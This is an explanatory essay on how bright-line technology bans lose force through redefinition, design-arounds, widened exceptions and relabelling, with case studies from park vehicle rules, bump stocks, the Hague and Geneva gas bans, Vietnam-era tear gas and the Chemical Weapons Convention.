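# How bright-line bans on technology are eroded by redefinition and exceptions

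## What a bright-line ban is and how its wording can fail

A bright-line ban forbids something outright, without weighing costs and benefits case by case. Governments have applied such bans to technology for more than a century. In 1899 a group of states renounced shells that spread poison gas. Later treaties banned blinding lasers and landmines, and some American cities stopped their police from using facial recognition. Current proposals would prohibit certain AI capabilities.

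Some bright-line bans lose force even though nobody repeals them or admits to breaking them. People narrow the meaning of a key word, change a product so that the wording no longer covers it, or stretch an exception. How easily they can do this depends partly on how the drafters described what they were banning. Legal theorists have studied this problem for decades, mostly through everyday examples such as bans on dogs in restaurants and vehicles in parks.

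### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "nobody may drive faster than 55 miles per hour", settles in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as "drive safely", names a goal and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, used these two instructions to show how rules and standards divide up power. A police officer who enforces the 55 limit decides only how fast a car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what speed is too fast and whom to excuse.

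Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. The rule has a justification, and it picks out a class of cases that usually but not always fits that justification. For example, legislators who set the driving age at sixteen want responsible drivers on the road. Their rule is over-inclusive because it catches harmless cases, such as fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it misses harmful ones, such as adults who drive recklessly. "Entrenched" means that officials follow the rule even where it fits badly. If they waived the age limit for every fifteen-year-old who seemed competent, it would be only a rule of thumb. Better drafting can reduce the misfit but can't remove it. Even a rule that fits perfectly when it is written may fit badly once something appears that its authors could not have imagined, and new technology appears all the time.

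Schauer also points to an asymmetry between making exceptions to a rule and extending it. Suppose a restaurant has a rule that no dogs are allowed. A judge who extends the rule to bears and pigs seems to claim more power than one who lets in a well-behaved guide dog, because the rule's author could have mentioned bears and did not. Schauer warns that this impression rests on a contestable view of which official errors are worse. But where officials hold that view, a ban will tend to shrink, because they will readily excuse harmless cases and hesitate to add harmful ones.

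Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules cost more to create, because drafters must work out their content beforehand, while standards cost more to apply, because each person, and later each judge, has to work out what they require. When people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it. This is a large part of the attraction of a bright line. A soldier or an engineer can see what is off limits without hiring a lawyer, although the same clarity also helps people who want to get as close to the line as possible without crossing it.

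### The parts of a prohibition

The best-known example in this literature is a rule against vehicles in a park, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart posed in 1958. Hart thought the rule plainly covered a car. *No Vehicles in the Park* (Schlag, 1999) recounts that Lon Fuller replied by asking about a Second World War truck set on a pedestal as a memorial, and that later writers added ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs. According to *Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (Tamanaha, 2008), Hart held that a rule has a core literal meaning that readers can settle without considering its purpose, while Fuller held that interpreting a rule always involves its purpose. Tamanaha saw a strong consensus for Hart. A ban needs something like Hart's core to bind people who dislike it, but a reader who ignores purpose altogether cannot apply the ban to an object that does the same harm under another description.

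American national parks have a real version of the rule. Under the regulation that the National Park Service's *NPS Wilderness Regulations* (2022) reproduces, nobody may operate a motor vehicle except on park roads, in parking areas and on certain routes. Like most prohibitions, it has five parts:

- who it binds (anyone in the park)
- the act (operating)
- the object (a motor vehicle)
- the circumstances (on park land)
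- the exceptions (the roads, parking areas and routes)

An evader needs to get around only one part of a ban's wording. A rule against operating vehicles in a park would not cover Fuller's truck, because nobody operates a memorial. Read alone, the word "operating" would also let someone leave a working truck on the grass as long as nobody drove it. A weapons treaty that forbids use but not manufacture has the same gap. If the park rule bound only visitors, a visitor could pay a park contractor to do the driving.

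A rule can also be evaded through the circumstances in which it applies. *Evading international law* (Búzás, 2017) gives an example. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines refugees as people outside their own country. In 2001 Britain, which wanted fewer asylum seekers from the Czech Republic, arranged to post immigration officers at Prague airport, where they stopped would-be applicants, most of them Roma, from leaving. British courts accepted that the Convention did not cover people who had not left their country. The Convention imposes a duty to protect people, but the same manoeuvre would work equally well on a ban.

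### Five ways to define the forbidden thing

Most problems with technology bans concern the thing being banned. Drafters have five basic ways to describe it, and rules about vehicles on American public land include examples of nearly all of them.

- A list names the forbidden items one by one: no cars, no trucks, no motorcycles. Anyone can check it, but a new kind of machine stays outside until someone adds it. The National Park Service hedges against this by introducing its own examples with the words "includes, but is not limited to".
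- A design test covers things by what their makers designed them to do. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) exempts motorized wheelchairs from the park ban and defines them as devices "designed solely for" people with impaired mobility. An inspector can look at the object and the maker's documents and need not guess at anyone's plans. The maker, for its part, can redesign the object or describe the design differently.
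- A purpose test covers things by what the holder intends to do with them. A federal rule on off-road vehicles, in the copy that FindLaw publishes, makes an exception for fire and police vehicles "when used for emergency purpose". The same truck is legal on the way to a fire and illegal on the way to a picnic. Redesign is no help to an evader here, but a false account of the trip might be.
- An effect test covers things by what they do or can do, whatever the intention. Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, joked that Congress had settled Hart's puzzle, because federal law counts as a vehicle any contrivance "used, or capable of being used" for transport on land. Baby carriages, skateboards and wheelchairs all qualify. A definition like that is very hard to design around, and no park could live with it unless it made exceptions.
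- A threshold test covers things above a measured quantity. When the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to admit electric bicycles to wildlife refuges, it capped the motor at one horsepower. A threshold is easy to check, and it gives manufacturers a number to stay under. Búzás describes banks doing this with the first Basel Accord, an agreement on bank capital that made credit guarantees of more than one year expensive. Banks wrote guarantees for 364 days and renewed them again and again.

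Real definitions often combine these approaches. A drafter might list the banned technologies for clarity and add an effect test to cover new ones.

### Routes of erosion

Redefinition narrows a ban by giving one of its terms a new or contested meaning while the text stays the same. In a mild case, national park regulations had defined a bicycle since 1983 as a device "propelled solely by human power", and they counted almost anything that ran on electric power, including an electric bicycle, as a motor vehicle. In August 2019 the Secretary of the Interior, David Bernhardt, ordered the department's agencies to exempt e-bikes from the definition of a motor vehicle, according to the National Park Service. The parks' amended regulation appeared in the Federal Register (2020) more than a year later. In the meantime, National Parks Traveler published the objection that no park manager could lawfully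 open backcountry trails to e-bikes while the old text stood. The order did not apply to the Forest Service, which in 2022 classed an e-bike as a type of motor vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Bicycles (E-Bikes) on Federal Lands*, so the same bicycle can be a motor vehicle in a national forest but not in a national park.

Governments can change what a treaty requires by argument alone. Duroy (2026), in *When intelligence accountability backfires*, concluded that the legal justifications liberal democracies gave for their intelligence activities after the attacks of September 2001 changed what the law required of them without any change to its text. A justification can make the norm vaguer if other states contest it, or more precise but more permissive if they accept it. If a court endorses the justification, a limit on what states may do can turn into a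 procedure for doing it. When a state offers no justification and few others condemn it, the obligation starts to look optional. Duroy limits these findings to intelligence, so applying them to weapons or AI is a plausible conjecture.

A design-around changes a product or practice just enough to fall outside the wording of a ban while keeping its function. American federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's still finger. The federal firearms agency, ATF, classed rifles with bump stocks as machine guns, but in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that ATF had no authority to do so. It reasoned that the trigger resets between shots,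 so each shot, however rapid, comes from a separate function of the trigger. ATF argued unsuccessfully that this reading made the ban easy to evade. Justice Alito agreed with the result but conceded that the Congress that passed the law would not have seen "any material difference" between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock (quoted in Justia's *Why the Supreme Court's Decision in Garland v. Cargill*, 2024).

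The machine-gun definition concerns what a weapon can do, but the drafters tied that effect to one mechanism. A bump stock produces much the same effect by a different mechanism.

An exception grows when officials apply it to more people, purposes or circumstances than its drafters had in mind. How easily they can do this depends a good deal on the wording. In the federal off-road rule, a fire engine qualifies only in an emergency, and a lawnmower only while being used as a lawnmower. The separate exception for "official use" vehicles doesn't require an emergency or a particular task, so an agency could widen it just by treating more of its driving as official. Electric bicycles are the last exception on the list.

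People bound by a ban may also get someone it doesn't cover to do the banned act for them. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, mention investors who trade through friends and relatives, and firms that keep workers at enough distance to call them independent contractors and escape liability. Similarly, if a city forbids its police to run a certain kind of search, they can get around the ban if they can ask a neighbouring force to run it.

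One way to evade a ban is to relabel the purpose of the banned practice, without changing the practice or the text of the ban. The international whaling convention lets governments issue permits to catch whales "for purposes of scientific research". In 1987, right after a moratorium on commercial whaling came into force, Japan launched a research programme under that clause and continued whaling. Búzás counts this as evasion, partly because of the timing and partly because of what Japanese officials said about their aims. Rules that depend on purpose are especially vulnerable to relabelling, because it is hard to prove what someone actually intends.

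All five routes differ from violation. Búzás calls evasion a false positive because the evader keeps to the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, so the conduct looks like compliance and can have the effect of a breach. Soviet whalers, by contrast, secretly disregarded quotas, size limits and closed seasons. Closer monitoring could have exposed them, but it does little against a government that acts in the open and claims to comply. Secret violation also leaves the rule's meaning intact, since violators hide what they do only when everyone agrees that the rule forbids it. Repeal and withdrawal end the obligation, but someone has to announce them and take the blame.

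### The case for exceptions

Exceptions are often the weak point of a ban, but drafters have good reasons to write them. Every rule catches harmless cases, and a park that kept out ambulances as well as cars would soon lose public support for its ban on cars. Drafters also cannot foresee every harmless case. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logic for Hart's view that a legal rule can bind even though nobody can state all its exceptions.

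Exceptions also make governments more willing to agree to a ban. Governments that cannot foresee their future needs treat escape clauses as insurance, and some would not sign without them. If a treaty was only possible with an exception for the police, the fair comparison is with having no treaty, rather than with a stricter one that nobody would have joined.

Katz and Sandroni offer a mathematical argument that law cannot do without this kind of flexibility. They model a legal system as a function L that takes the set of options a person has and returns the legal ones. Suppose someone under deadly attack can kill the attacker, die or flee. The law then permits only the last two:

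L(kill, die, flee) = {die, flee}

Remove the chance to flee, and the law of self-defence permits killing:

L(kill, die) = {kill, die}

So a person who wants to kill can make it legal by cutting off their own escape route. Lawmakers can respond with an anti-evasion rule that keeps killing illegal for anyone who had an exit and gave it up. The schemer can then choose a place that has no exit to begin with. If lawmakers extend the rule to that choice, the schemer can start earlier still, and so on. Katz and Sandroni prove that only a "strict" law entirely prevents this kind of evasion. A strict law classifies each act as legal or illegal regardless of what the alternatives were or how the situation came about, so it could not make exceptions for self-defence or duress.

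A bright-line ban without exceptions is strict in this sense, which helps explain its appeal. Once an exception depends on circumstances, people have a reason to arrange the circumstances to fit it. But the model assumes that everyone agrees which act is which. It treats a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock as two different options, one illegal and one legal, so the law counts as impossible to evade even though a shooter who switches to the bump stock gives up very little. Redefinition and design-around happen before the model applies, when someone decides what a device or act counts as.

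Scholars disagree about where loopholes come from. The usual explanation is Schauer's mismatch between a rule and its justification. Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, argued that most loopholes have nothing to do with that mismatch. Katz's *The Real Reason for Loopholes* argues that because law weighs several criteria at once, it is subject to the same paradoxes as voting systems, which people can manipulate by controlling which options are available. The later paper with Sandroni presents this idea as a complement to the usual explanation, which seems right for bans on technology. Ill-fitting words explain the bump stock well enough, but competing aims better explain why exceptions for defence, policing or research are so hard to close, since the people who wrote the ban wanted those things too.

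### How to tell whether a definition held

We can judge how well a definition resisted circumvention by checking whether anyone kept the forbidden function while claiming to comply, and whether anyone later closed the gap. The function is the capability or result the drafters wanted to prevent, not a particular product. The federal definition of a machine gun did badly on this test. Bump stocks let their owners fire rapidly within the letter of the law. ATF later banned them, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban.

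The e-bike is a harder case. If the drafters of the park rule wanted to keep noise and exhaust off the trails, the exemption corrected an overreach. If they wanted to keep out anything faster than a person can pedal, it allowed what they meant to forbid. The test can't be applied until the ban's purpose is settled, so if the parties disagree about the purpose, the result will be uncertain.

If nobody tried to get around a ban, its survival is weak evidence that its wording works. The definition may have been excellent, or nobody may have wanted the technology enough to look for a gap. Comparative studies of weapon bans treat the second explanation as a serious possibility. We can learn more from bans that stood in the way of an army, a police force or a company with a strong reason to continue.

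## Poison gas before 1993: the Hague Declaration and the Geneva Protocol

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague renounced a weapon that hardly existed yet. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), committed them not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Twenty-seven states joined, including every conference participant except the United States (Bunn, 1969, *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*). The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody had fully developed gas shells and that gas was as humane as other ways of fighting.

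The wording limits the ban in three ways. "Projectiles" covers only gas delivered in something fired or thrown. "Asphyxiating or deleterious" leaves room to argue about whether milder gases count. "Sole object" limits the ban to projectiles designed only to spread gas. The drafters may have chosen this last phrase to protect ordinary explosive shells, which also give off harmful fumes, but it exempts any gas shell designed with a second function as well.

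The declaration also applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side. This happened no later than 1917, when the United States, a non-party, entered the First World War. By then the belligerents had been using gas for more than two years.

### From tear gas to Ypres

In 1913 British officials noticed one of the gaps. They concluded that the wording allowed a tear-producing substance with no asphyxiating or deleterious effect, "although contrary to its spirit", as Bunn reports. France was the first to use the gap. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, French police already had tear gas, and from August 1914 the army fired rifle grenades filled with it. France held that tear gas was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious.

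The German army fired irritant shells at the British near Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and at the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915, with little effect. German lawyers defended one type of shell by arguing that it also scattered shrapnel, so spreading gas was not its sole object. Bunn adds that this was not Germany's main justification for using gas.

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine into the opposing trenches, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1*. The Hague Declaration covered projectiles, and the cylinders were not projectiles, so the most effective gas attack up to that time fell outside its wording. The Germans also fired tear-gas shells into the cloud, and because these were projectiles, Germany needed a different argument for them.

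There is little evidence that Germany chose gas cylinders to get around the Hague Declaration. The German army had already tried shells, found that they did not work and looked for another method, so engineering alone could explain the choice. Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, reports that historians have found no document showing why Germany decided to use gas at Ypres. The chemist Fritz Haber, who directed the attack, claimed in the 1920s that the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had apparently checked the law himself and had no doubt that his orders were legal.

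The argument over the wording reached the British House of Commons within a month. On 18 May 1915 a member named Denman asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas that did not come from a projectile. Tennant, the minister who answered, conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but he thought it obvious that the drafters had meant to ban spreading gas by any means (Hansard, 1915). Tennant read the declaration by its purpose, as Fuller read the park rule, but no court could choose between this reading and the literal one.

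Tennant's own government did not follow his reading for long. In September 1915 British troops released chlorine from cylinders at Loos, copying Haber's method. The British commander, Sir John French, had denounced the Ypres attack as a breach of Germany's Hague commitments, but such protests were rare. Vec cites a specialist on the French side of the gas war who could find no French protest, and the historian Isabel Hull, who found that France concentrated on catching up.

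Both sides eventually justified their use of gas as reprisal, an otherwise illegal act in answer to an enemy's illegal act. Germany said it was answering French gas. When the ICRC appealed to all belligerents in February 1918 to stop, the Allies said they were answering German gas. As Vec points out, a state that pleads reprisal implies that the act would otherwise be illegal. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the declaration never covered gas released from cylinders.

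The literal arguments mattered less as the war went on, because artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas, and their shells were "projectiles". After the war, some jurists defended even these shells, arguing that spreading gas was not the shells' only purpose because their main purpose was to render the enemy harmless. Every weapon has that purpose, so under this reading the declaration would have banned nothing.

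A separate Hague rule, adopted in 1899 and repeated in 1907, forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" without mentioning projectiles. Before the war, legal commentators mostly took it to mean poisoned wells, food and blades. Afterwards, German authors argued that gas was not poison. Since this broader rule was in force and did not stop anyone either, it is hard to blame the gas war on the drafting of the declaration. The gaps made the first steps easier to defend, but the German general staff had published a manual in 1902 that allowed a state at war any means necessary to achieve its aim, and Germany's enemies adopted gas within months of being attacked with it.

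### The Geneva Protocol

In the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, the victors described the banned weapons differently. They barred Germany from making or importing "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and noted in passing that their use was already prohibited. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts from five powers concluded that the only practicable ban was on using gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how the American delegate Elihu Root bypassed the experts by proposing the Versailles wording, which most governments had already accepted. The Washington treaty never came into force, because France objected to its rules on submarines. In 1925 the United States proposed the same wording at a League of Nations conference in Geneva, and Poland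 had bacteriological warfare added to the ban.

The resulting Geneva Protocol closed two of the gaps in the 1899 declaration. It does not mention projectiles, so it applies whether gas comes from a shell, a cylinder or an aircraft. It also has no "sole object" test, so adding shrapnel to a gas shell does not exempt it. The words "or other" extended the ban to mustard gas, which experts of the time classed as an irritant rather than as asphyxiating or poisonous. Mustard gas had caused eight times as many Allied casualties as all other gases together, though few deaths. The phrase is a short list followed by a catch-all, so much depends on how much the catch-all covers.

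The drafters limited the Geneva Protocol's ban to "use in war" only. *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969) lists what that leaves lawful: research, testing and production of gas and germ weapons, and any use of gas by police. Governments had a practical reason to go no further, since many war gases had commercial uses. As early as 1920, a French delegate to the League of Nations had argued that nobody could prevent the use of these gases without preventing their manufacture. League experts worked on this problem for several more years before they arrived at what is now called the general purpose criterion.

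The parties also agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this made the Protocol a contract. It did not protect colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined, and if one party used gas, its opponent could use gas in return.

Many governments made this explicit in reservations, which limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France, the first to ratify, declared that the Protocol would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose armed forces "or whose allies" failed to respect the ban. The Soviet Union, Britain, Belgium and others made similar declarations. According to Bunn, the reference to allies went beyond the ordinary right to suspend a treaty that the other side has broken. If Japan, as Germany's ally, had used gas in China before France fell in 1940, France's reservation would have allowed it to use gas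 against Germany, even though Germany had used none.

These reservations turned a ban on using gas into a ban on using it first. They also gave every government a justification for keeping a stockpile, since it could not credibly threaten to retaliate without one. Most parties have withdrawn the reservations since states adopted the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which apply whatever the enemy does.

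In the Second World War the European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. The Protocol is probably part of the reason, but how much it mattered is uncertain. Bunn relies on the historian Frederic Brown, who judged that Britain held back mainly because it feared German retaliation. Brown thought the law helped indirectly, by reinforcing soldiers' dislike of gas and giving them an excuse not to prepare for it. Meselson thinks the Protocol mattered more, arguing that it put gas in a category of its own and gave both sides a clear standard.

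The exceptions fit Brown's account better. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted only three important, definitely known cases of chemical warfare between 1918 and the early 1970s. Italy gassed Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both were parties to the Geneva Protocol, and Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China had much ability to retaliate with gas. A better definition would not have helped Ethiopia, because the Protocol plainly covered Italy's gas. The third case was Vietnam, where the dispute was entirely about the definition.

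### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

In 1965, American forces in South Vietnam began using CS, a strong tear gas that Britain had developed for riot control. By September 1969 they had spread about 7,000 tons of it. They also sprayed herbicides, first to clear cover along roads and later to kill rice in areas held by the Viet Cong. According to NTI, an American non-profit, Hungary charged at the United Nations in 1966 that both practices broke the Protocol.

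The United States was not a party to the Protocol. The Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry had campaigned against ratification in 1926, and the Senate had never voted on it. The United States nevertheless voted in 1966 for a General Assembly resolution that demanded strict observance of the Protocol's principles, which passed by 91 votes to none with 4 abstentions. It then argued that the Protocol did not ban tear gas and herbicides, rather than replying that the Protocol did not bind it.

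The Protocol's English and French texts are equally authentic, but they differ on which gases are banned. The English text bans asphyxiating, poisonous "or other" gases, where the French has "ou similaires" ("or similar"). Taken alone, "other" could cover any gas, while "similar" suggests a gas that does comparable harm.

Bunn sets out the case for the American reading. Lawyers usually interpret a general word at the end of a list in the light of the specific words before it, which brings "other" close to "similar". An early English draft of the Versailles clause had in fact said "similar", and there is no record that anyone meant to change the meaning by replacing it with "other". Root believed that the Versailles wording restated the Hague rules, which Britain and France had not thought covered tear gas. In 1924 League experts reported that police forces used tear gas to capture criminals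 without loss of life. The delegates at Geneva a year later had that report, but there is no record that they discussed tear gas. If they had wanted to ban it in war, somebody would probably have mentioned it. American officials also made the moral argument that it would be odd to forbid soldiers to use on an enemy what governments use on their own citizens, especially if the alternative is a grenade.

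Buergenthal (1970), in *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, argues for the broad reading. He contends that "gaz toxiques" in French usage includes any chemical that armies use for its toxic effect on living things, so the term covers tear gas even without the word "similaires". The drafting history also partly favours a broad ban. At Washington, the American delegation's advisory committee wanted to prohibit all gases, "whether toxic or nontoxic", and the Navy's General Board warned that nobody could draw a clear line between lethal gases and those that disable temporarily.

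The best evidence for the broad reading comes from 1930, when Britain asked the other governments in a League commission how they interpreted the Protocol. Britain held that the Protocol banned tear gas in war. France agreed, despite the use of tear gas by police, and said that the two texts had the same meaning. Ten more states agreed, including Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the United States openly disagreed, but most of the 27 governments present said nothing, and the commission left the question open.

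The drafting history supports the American reading at least as well as the opposing one. But what the parties later say a treaty means also counts in interpreting it, and in 1930 nearly all those who spoke took the opposing view. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1971), an internal government paper, acknowledged that most parties disagreed with the American interpretation. It said that the International Court of Justice, if asked, would probably reject at least the part about tear gas.

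Herbicides raise a different problem, because the drafters did not know such weapons were possible. The League's experts had reported in 1924 that gas did not appear to affect vegetation. Bunn therefore doubted that the chemical ban covered plant killers, although the phrase "all analogous liquids, materials or devices" is literally broad enough to include them. Buergenthal drew the opposite conclusion from the same report, reasoning that the drafters could not have meant to exempt a weapon they had never heard of. The Polish delegate did mention crops in 1925, but only as a target for bacteria.

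In December 1969 the General Assembly tried to settle both questions with resolution 2603 A. It declared that the generally recognised rules embodied in the Protocol forbid the use in international conflicts of any chemical agent that might be employed for its "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". This was close to an effect test, and it plainly covered both CS and herbicides. Three years earlier almost every state had endorsed the ban in a resolution that had not defined what it covered. The 1969 resolution passed by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. Most NATO members and several other military powers opposed it or abstained, and many of these states were parties to the Protocol. Such resolutions do not bind states, and the lack of support from so many governments with large armies made this one weak evidence of a shared understanding.

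Britain then changed sides by redefining its terms. In 1930 it had held that the Protocol banned tear gas but not smoke screens. In 1970 the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament that CS was a smoke, less toxic than the screening smokes excluded in 1930, and was therefore outside the Protocol. Buergenthal called this untenable, because neither the Protocol nor earlier British statements distinguished between more and less toxic tear gases.

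The American exception had a clearer boundary, at least on paper. It covered agents that governments "commonly use to control riots by their own people". Bunn thought this wording was reasonably precise and would probably allow only CS and an older tear gas, CN. But for a time American forces also used adamsite, a vomiting agent that fails this test. The larger problem was that the test limited which chemicals soldiers could use, but not how they could use them. Officials had justified tear gas as a way to spare civilians when the enemy hid among them. Bunn cites reports that helicopters dropped tear-gas grenades on Viet Cong positions and B-52s then bombed the people the gas had driven out or disabled. Meselson found that most of the CS was used in ordinary military operations like these, and thought the shift was almost inevitable, because an army that has the munitions will have many more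 chances to use them this way than to rescue civilians. The herbicide exception grew in the same way, from killing weeds along roads to killing food crops with the same chemicals.

Meselson argued instead for keeping the rule at "no gas", because no other line would be as simple for enemies to agree on. The 1971 report warned that an adversary that had reserved the right to retaliate could treat American tear gas as a first use of chemical weapons and respond with something worse, although this had not happened in Vietnam. But it also cited the military's evidence that tear gas had saved lives, for example when rescuers reached airmen shot down among enemy troops. President Nixon had sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 with the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and the Foreign Relations Committee would not move it forward on those terms. The United States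 ratified it in 1975, the same year that Executive Order 11850 restricted American first use of both in war.

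## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban by purpose, supported by lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. Its 193 members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, whatever an enemy does. The convention also created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A ban on possession is harder to define than a ban on using gas in war, because it requires a way to distinguish weapons from the contents of ordinary chemical plants, and industry uses many of the same substances.

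### How Article II works

The definition is in Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes. Applying it to a substance takes three steps.

The first is to decide whether the substance is a toxic chemical. This means any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them for a time or injure them permanently through its "chemical action on life processes". It doesn't matter how the chemical was made or whether it is in a shell or a storage tank. This effect test is very wide, covering nerve agents, chlorine and tear gas, but also many medicines and pesticides. Harm to plants doesn't count. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the convention's preamble recognises a ban on herbicides in warfare, but a herbicide could fall under the definition itself only if someone used it to harm people or animals.

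The second step is to look at the purpose. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for one of four permitted purposes:

- peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military activities that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare (burning a poisonous rocket fuel, for example)
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

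This is the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* stresses that prohibition is the default. If the drafters had listed forbidden purposes instead, a government could have looked for a hostile use not on the list.

The third step requires the "types and quantities" of the chemical to be consistent with its purpose, even when that purpose is permitted. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, but it has no use for a tonne. Inspectors can measure the quantity, so they don't have to rely only on the holder's account of its plans.

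The same steps apply to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals. Munitions and other equipment instead count as chemical weapons if they are "specifically designed" for use in chemical attacks. Each component is a chemical weapon by itself, so a government can't escape the ban by storing its shells and nerve agent in separate depots.

### Where the criterion came from

The drafters of the convention inherited most of this. The Trench's *Contributions from the 1925 Geneva Protocol to the BTWC* (2025) traces the division into agent, delivery system and equipment back to the Treaty of Versailles. The purpose test came later, from people who had given up trying to ban particular gases. Experts at the Washington conference had ruled out restricting the manufacture of particular gases because they had peacetime uses. Some thought laws might limit the quantities, but The Trench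 reports that most considered even that unworkable.

The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which Britain submitted to the disarmament conference in Geneva, prohibited using any harmful substance "for the purpose of injuring an adversary". It also banned preparations in peacetime. States could not make, trade or possess substances "exclusively suited" to chemical warfare, except in the quantities needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. They could keep substances with both peaceful and military uses, unless they intended to use them in breach of the ban.

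The disarmament conference failed, but the idea survived in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both treaties dropped the division into two groups and applied one test to every agent. This was an improvement because nobody has to decide whether a substance has any peaceful use before knowing which rule applies. But a similar division returned in the lists that guide inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

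### What the schedules do

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They determine what governments must report and what inspectors may visit.

| Schedule | What it contains | What a listing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and precursors with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | Production only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with a ceiling of one tonne per country; declarations in advance; inspections |
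| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large quantities | Yearly declarations above set amounts; inspections of larger producers and users; limits on trade |
| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene | Yearly declarations above 30 tonnes; inspections of some of the largest producers |

The schedules often describe whole families of molecules, so a chemical can be scheduled without being named. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention, reports that governments had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023. Inspectors also check chemicals outside the schedules. Firms must report many unlisted organic chemicals if they produce enough of them, with extra requirements for those that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

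The drafters saw that people might mistake these lists for the ban itself. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the lists, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". People still make the mistake. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes Schedule 1 as a list of banned chemicals, as did an earlier report in Arms Control Today. The FAQ that India's NACWC provides for companies says that Schedule 1 chemicals are "Chemical Weapons", implying that the others are not.

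This does little harm in a newspaper headline, but it could matter in a statute. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act defines a toxic chemical as "any scheduled chemical" with harmful effects. Taken alone, that definition limits the convention's effect test to listed chemicals, which would exclude chlorine and any unlisted nerve agent. Legislators can write a narrower law than the treaty requires without intending to weaken the ban, because customs officers and prosecutors find lists much easier to apply than intentions.

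### One cylinder of chlorine

Chlorine is not on any of the schedules. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, and The Trench argues that this volume would overwhelm any inspection system. The negotiators of the 1980s and early 1990s also didn't expect anyone to use it as a weapon again.

Chlorine gas can kill, so it is a toxic chemical. But a cylinder of it at a water treatment plant is not a chemical weapon, because the plant's operators intend it for disinfecting water, which is a peaceful purpose, and both the chemical and the amount are normal for that job.

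If soldiers take the cylinder, put it in a barrel bomb and load it onto a helicopter, the gas is unchanged but no longer has a permitted purpose, so it is now a chemical weapon. It doesn't matter that a factory built the cylinder for industrial use, because the chemical counts separately from its container. Strictly speaking, the gas became a weapon when someone in authority set it aside to hurt people, perhaps while it was still at the waterworks, where an inspector would have seen only a cylinder of chlorine.

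The Syrian government joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It had no obligation to give up the chlorine that its waterworks used. Reports of chlorine bombs began in April 2014, while ships were still carrying the stockpile away.

International investigators attributed several of the attacks to the government. In 2016 a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that Syrian military helicopters had dropped devices that released toxic substances, most likely chlorine, on Talmenes in 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015. The OPCW later created its own Investigation and Identification Team, which found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine cylinders on a hospital in Ltamenah in 2017, on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma in April 2018. The team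 identified 43 people killed in the Douma attack.

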